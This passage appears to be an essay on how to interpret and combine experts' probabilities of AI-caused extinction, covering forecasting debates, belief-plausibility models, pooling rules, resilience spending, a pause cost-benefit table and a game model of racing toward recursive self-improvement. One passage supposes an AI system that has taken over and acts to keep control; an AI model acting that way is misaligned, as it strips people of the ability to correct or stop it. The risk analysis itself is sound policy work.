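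The economist Tyler Cowen thinks people should go ahead with AI because nobody can foresee where it will lead. He compares it to printing and fossil fuels, whose effects nobody had much idea of at the beginning, and calls extinction a distant possibility, like every other imaginable future. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), answers that ignorance is no reason to expect a good outcome. If astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching the Earth, nobody would know what it was going to do, and few people would find that reassuring. Listing 100 things the aliens might want wouldn't show that the chance of their killing everyone is 1%, because the possibilities needn't be equally likely.

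Cowen's better point is that it is easier to describe how the world could end than how billions of people will adapt to a new technology, so people may become more pessimistic the longer they discuss the future. This is a good reason to distrust estimates that rest mainly on vivid stories, though it doesn't show how far to lower them.

Alexander's rule for ignorance has a similar flaw to the list of 100 possibilities. He says that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50% chance. But someone who divides the future into extinction and survival would then give extinction a 50% chance, while someone who divides it into extinction, permanent disempowerment and everything else would presumably give extinction a one-in-three chance. Pure ignorance doesn't support any particular number. In practice nobody is that ignorant about AI, as Alexander points out in *In Continued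 Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). People know that past technologies haven't destroyed the world, and that AI is more likely to do so than a minor invention such as a new nutcracker.

Alexander's main argument for using percentages is that people understand words such as "unlikely" in different ways. Percentages also make it easier to notice when somebody changes their mind. In 2023 Alexander put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33%. A year later he gave a 20% chance that it will do so before 2100. The 2100 cutoff may explain part of the drop, but readers would not have noticed any change if he had written "quite possible" both times.

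Forecasts of one-off events can also be useful. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. On 11 February 2022 they raised it to 70%, while some commentators were still ruling out an invasion. The invasion began 13 days later. But these forecasters could draw on many past invasions and on satellite images of troops gathering. Forecasters know much less about what the weeks before an AI takeover would look like.

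Harford objects instead that even an accurate forecast may not help anyone decide what to do. He retells a story about a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast how much computing power the world would want. The forecast might have been exactly right, but the planners hadn't considered whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a 10% chance of extinction doesn't tell a government whether to guard biological laboratories, inspect data centres or limit what AI agents are allowed to do. Harford questions whether the "ritual exchange" of p(doom) is a good way to start discussing those choices. Separate odds for each step, like Joseph Carlsmith's, are more useful here because they at least show where someone thinks the process could be stopped.

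### Belief and Plausibility

Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, would keep the numbers but ask for more of them. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) explains his approach with a six-sided die. Someone has seen only three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, and wants to predict the next roll.

| What the person wants to know | Answer | Reason |
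|---|---|---|
| How strong is the evidence for a star? (Belief) | 1/6 | One face in six definitely has a star |
| How likely is a star? (Probability) | 1/3 | One of the three faces seen has a star |
| How much room does the evidence leave for a star? (Plausibility) | 4/6 | Only two faces in six are definitely blank |

The gap between Belief and Plausibility is 3/6, the share of faces the person hasn't seen. It shrinks as they see more faces, and the three answers are the same once they have seen all six. The roll is still random, but they are no longer ignorant about the die. Lohn thinks ignorance is by far the larger part of the uncertainty about AI, and that a single probability is a poor way to express it.

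He suggests recording an expert's opinion as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). The die gives [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and

probability = C ÷ (C + N).

An expert who gives catastrophe a 25% chance could mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], since 0.25 ÷ 1 is 25%. In that case the expert claims to know everything relevant, and Belief and Plausibility are both 25%. But the expert could also mean [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], because 0.001 ÷ 0.004 is 25% too. Then there is almost no evidence either way, so Belief is only 0.1% and Plausibility is 99.7%.

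If both experts had to make a single bet today, they could reasonably accept the same odds, but they should disagree about what to do next. More research would not help the first expert, who has nothing left to learn. It could change the second expert's estimate to almost any value, so the second expert should be willing to give up much more for tests, or for time to run them.

Lohn applies this to the sceptics and worried specialists whom the Forecasting Research Institute brought together in 2023. He gives their estimates as 0.1% and 25%, close to the medians of 0.12% and 20% mentioned earlier. Both groups could have had the same Belief in catastrophe, because the values [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] give a probability of 0.1% and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] give 25%. They would then agree on the strength of the case for catastrophe and disagree only about the strength of the case against it and how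 much remains unknown. Lohn doubts that they did have the same Belief, because the worried group was impressed by the precedent of more intelligent species driving out less intelligent ones, which suggests a higher Belief, but nobody asked the participants the questions that would settle it.

The formula for probability can give strange results when evidence is scarce. Someone who has seen only one face of the die, and found a star on it, would have [1/6, 0, 5/6]. The formula gives a 100% chance of rolling a star, although five faces are unknown. It would also give a 100% chance of catastrophe for an expert who knew one weak argument for catastrophe and none against it.

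Alexander thinks a probability doesn't need to show how much someone knows. He would give a 50% chance of heads to a fair coin, to a coin biased in an unknown direction, and to a completely unfamiliar process whose outcomes someone has sorted arbitrarily into "heads" and "tails". Anyone who wants to know how much evidence is behind the 50% can ask. Lohn's advice is similar. He wants policymakers to keep asking experts for a probability, and also to ask how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is and how strong the evidence against it is. The answers would still be guesses, as he admits, and experts have had less practice at guesses of this kind.

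### Combining 0.1% and 25%

A minister who hears 0.1% from one adviser and 25% from another might want to combine them into one figure. The ordinary average is about 12.6%. The geometric mean of the odds, the method Bates used, gives about 1.8%, because the square root of 0.001 × 0.333 is about 0.018. The choice of method alone therefore changes the answer by a factor of seven.

The ordinary average is right if the two advisers are equally likely to be correct, as in the earlier example of the pessimist and the optimist. The geometric mean makes more sense if both have looked at the same evidence and weighed it differently. It also has the technical advantage of giving the same result whether the advisers update on news before the minister combines their estimates, or the minister combines them first and then updates. If the news doubles the odds of catastrophe, the geometric mean is 3.5%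 either way, while the ordinary average is 20.1% if the advisers update first and 22.3% if the minister combines first. But the geometric mean is zero if even one adviser says exactly zero, whatever the other says.

The minister still has to make this choice when using Belief and Plausibility. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe, and shows that much depends on how they assign the remaining 85% and 80%.

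| The remaining 85% and 80% | Rule for combining | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

In the first row, each expert has some evidence for catastrophe and none against it, so their evidence reinforces each other's and the combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32%. In the other two rows, the experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on its absence with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so Belief becomes 0.03 ÷ 0.71. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance.

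Both rules assume that the experts are independent. If they have read the same papers, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which for two outcomes and equally trusted experts means taking the geometric mean of their odds. None of these methods can correct a mistake that all the experts share, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor see little point in averaging forecasts of extinction.

### Measures that pay off at any odds

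A government doesn't always need to combine the estimates. It can work out the lowest probability at which a measure is worth its cost, then check whether the whole range from 0.1% to 25% is above that. If the $10 billion measure works as well as its supporters say, it is worth its cost at any probability of 0.02% or more, which covers the whole range.

Measures that make society more resilient can be worthwhile even if the probability of extinction is zero. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, want a broad set of defences in which alignment is only one part, and call resilience the most neglected part. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and careful training at one company can't protect people from a model another company released.

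Power grids, hospitals and water systems are an obvious place to start taking precautions. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that AI is becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States faster than people can guard against the risks. An electricity company doesn't need a p(doom) to justify the expense of being able to run its network by hand when the software fails, because that ability would help after a storm or an ordinary hack as well as after an attack by an AI system.

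Resilience may not stay neglected for long. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion for "societal resilience", according to *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026). Much will depend on how the foundation spends the money.

A measure can be worth its cost at every probability in the range and still be far from enough at the higher ones. Manual controls would help people recover from a cyberattack, but they would do much less against an AI system that had taken over and was acting to keep control. If resilience removed a tenth of the risk, someone who had put it at 25% would still face 22.5%, while someone who had put it at 0.1% might reasonably decide that no further measures were needed.

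In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, argues that the risk from AI depends on how companies build it and how societies govern it, and that it is a mistake to treat AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds of disaster. If so, a single p(doom) is the wrong number for choosing a policy. Policymakers need an estimate for each option, just as a patient deciding whether to have an operation needs to know the chance of dying with it and without it. An expert might put p(doom) at 5% because they expect governments to regulate AI strictly. If officials took that low figure as a reason not to regulate, the estimate would no longer apply.

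Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noted that it is hard to say what "without it" means for AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids by assuming that nobody tries to deflect them. But AI companies try to make their models controllable anyway, because customers want models that follow instructions, so there is no clear case in which nobody works on safety.

Amodei proposes legislation based on five principles: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and controls on the pace of AI development. Mandatory risk assessments are probably the easiest to justify across the whole range, because they cost little compared with training a frontier model and are most useful to people who, like Lohn's second expert, still have almost everything to learn.

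Companies couldn't calculate the odds of extinction for such an assessment, but they would have to explain their reasoning, as Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to do. The main danger is that officials might take a completed assessment as proof of safety. Congress may consider the idea soon. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that AI legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans but Democrats will control both houses from January, though the White House may resist.

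There is also a case for acting before anyone agrees on the odds, because governments that wait may respond too late. Amodei describes political institutions as very slow in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. AI models, by contrast, took only about four years to go from barely being able to program to doing most of the programming at the leading companies.

### A pause depends on the number

Stopping AI development for a year is different, because the delay could also cause deaths. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

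To see how much the odds matter, suppose that AI would eventually prevent 20 million deaths a year, about a third of the world's total. Suppose also that a one-year pause would delay this by a year but remove a twentieth of the risk of extinction, perhaps because safety researchers would have time to catch up. The results below assume a world population of about eight billion.

| Odds of extinction without the pause | Lives saved on average | Lives lost to delay | Net effect |
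|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (first adviser) | 0.4 million | 20 million | 19.6 million lost |
| 1.8% (geometric mean of the odds) | 7 million | 20 million | 13 million lost |
| 12.6% (ordinary average) | 50 million | 20 million | 30 million saved |
| 25% (second adviser) | 100 million | 20 million | 80 million saved |

The pause breaks even at a probability of 5%, which is in the middle of the disputed range. The minister's choice between two ways of averaging would therefore decide whether the pause seems worthwhile.

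But the result depends just as heavily on how well the pause works. If it removed a fifth of the risk, it would be worthwhile at any p(doom) above 1.25%, but if it removed only a hundredth, it would be worthwhile only above 25%. Amodei doubts that a pause would help. He considers it infeasible and fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. If a pause let less careful developers take the lead, it could increase the risk, and then a higher p(doom) would weaken the case for pausing. Two people who argue about a pause by comparing their p(doom)s may actually disagree about how a pause would change the risk.

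Amodei wants to slow development without stopping it. In 2026, Kapoor and colleagues also accepted that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time. They seem more open to a slowdown than Narayanan and Kapoor were in 2024, when they rejected restrictions, but the 2026 discussion was mainly about how quickly society adopts AI.

The result is very different if the calculation includes people who haven't been born. With Adrian Kent's rough figure of 10¹⁷ lives at stake, the same pause would break even at odds of four in a billion, and the difference between 0.1% and 25% wouldn't matter. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God however unlikely his existence is, because the stakes are infinite. They are right to be wary of it, since it would justify almost any policy that might slightly reduce the risk, including contradictory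 ones such as pausing and having the most careful company race ahead. However, people who put the odds at 10% or more don't need the wager, because their case holds even if they count only people alive today.

### When a rival might start first

The discussion so far has assumed a single decision-maker, but several companies and countries are each deciding how fast to develop AI, and each has to guess what the others will do. Conitzer models this as a game between two players who can start recursive self-improvement or hold back. A player who starts gains a benefit of 1. Each self-improvement process also does expected damage of r to both players, measured on the same scale, and Conitzer at first assumes that the damage from the two processes adds up.

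| Payoff to a player | If the rival starts | If the rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| The player starts | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
| The player holds back | −r | 0 |

Starting changes the player's payoff by 1 − r whatever the rival does, so a self-interested player will start whenever r is below 1. But this can end in three ways.

| Value of r | What both players do | Payoff to each | Payoff if both had held back |
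|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Start | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3/4 | Start | −1/2 | 0 |
| 3/2 | Hold back | 0 | 0 |

The middle case, with r between 1/2 and 1, is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does what is best individually and both end up worse off.

A p(doom) affects the game through r, the probability of disaster multiplied by how bad the disaster would be compared with the benefit. If a disaster is ten times as bad as the benefit is good, a probability of 0.1% gives an r of 0.01 and a probability of 25% gives an r of 2.5, so the disputed range includes all three outcomes. If a disaster is 2,000 times as bad, r is at least 2 across that range, and neither player should start. Players who regard extinction as that much worse than the benefit could agree to hold back without agreeing on the probability.

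A second process of recursive self-improvement might add nothing to the danger, however, because the process may be either deadly or harmless no matter who starts it. Conitzer compares this to two people who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, and if the house is flammable, one person's candles are enough to burn it down. With an r of 3/2, each is better off without candles as long as the other doesn't light any. But if one is going to light them anyway, the other gets −1/2 by joining in and −3/2 by going without. Conitzer thinks people could end up lighting candles out of habit, because they had always used tiny ones, which never burned the house down, and carried on when only big ones were available. AI companies may likewise have got used to pushing ahead when their systems were weaker.

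The two games require different agreements. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by secretly breaking a promise to hold back, so the agreement needs inspections and penalties. In the flammable house, nobody wants to be the first to start, so it may be enough for each player to see that the other hasn't started.

Conitzer assumes that a player who holds back suffers only the damage from the rival's process. Amodei's fear of authoritarian states suggests that being left behind could be harmful in itself. Suppose damage adds up and r is 3/2, so that neither player should start under Conitzer's assumption. If being left behind lowers a player's payoff by an extra 1, a player whose rival starts gets −2 by starting too and −5/2 by holding back. Holding back is still best for both if each trusts the other to do the same, but now either might start for fear that the other will.

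Disagreement about the odds makes the flammable house more dangerous. A player who thinks r is 1/4 will start regardless of what the other does. The other player may think r is 3/2, but will still do better to join in once the first has started. The more optimistic player therefore decides for both, even if that player is wrong. Exchanging estimates of 0.1% and 25% wouldn't prevent this. The worried player would have to find out why the other's estimate is so low, and either show that the reasons are mistaken or discover that they are good.
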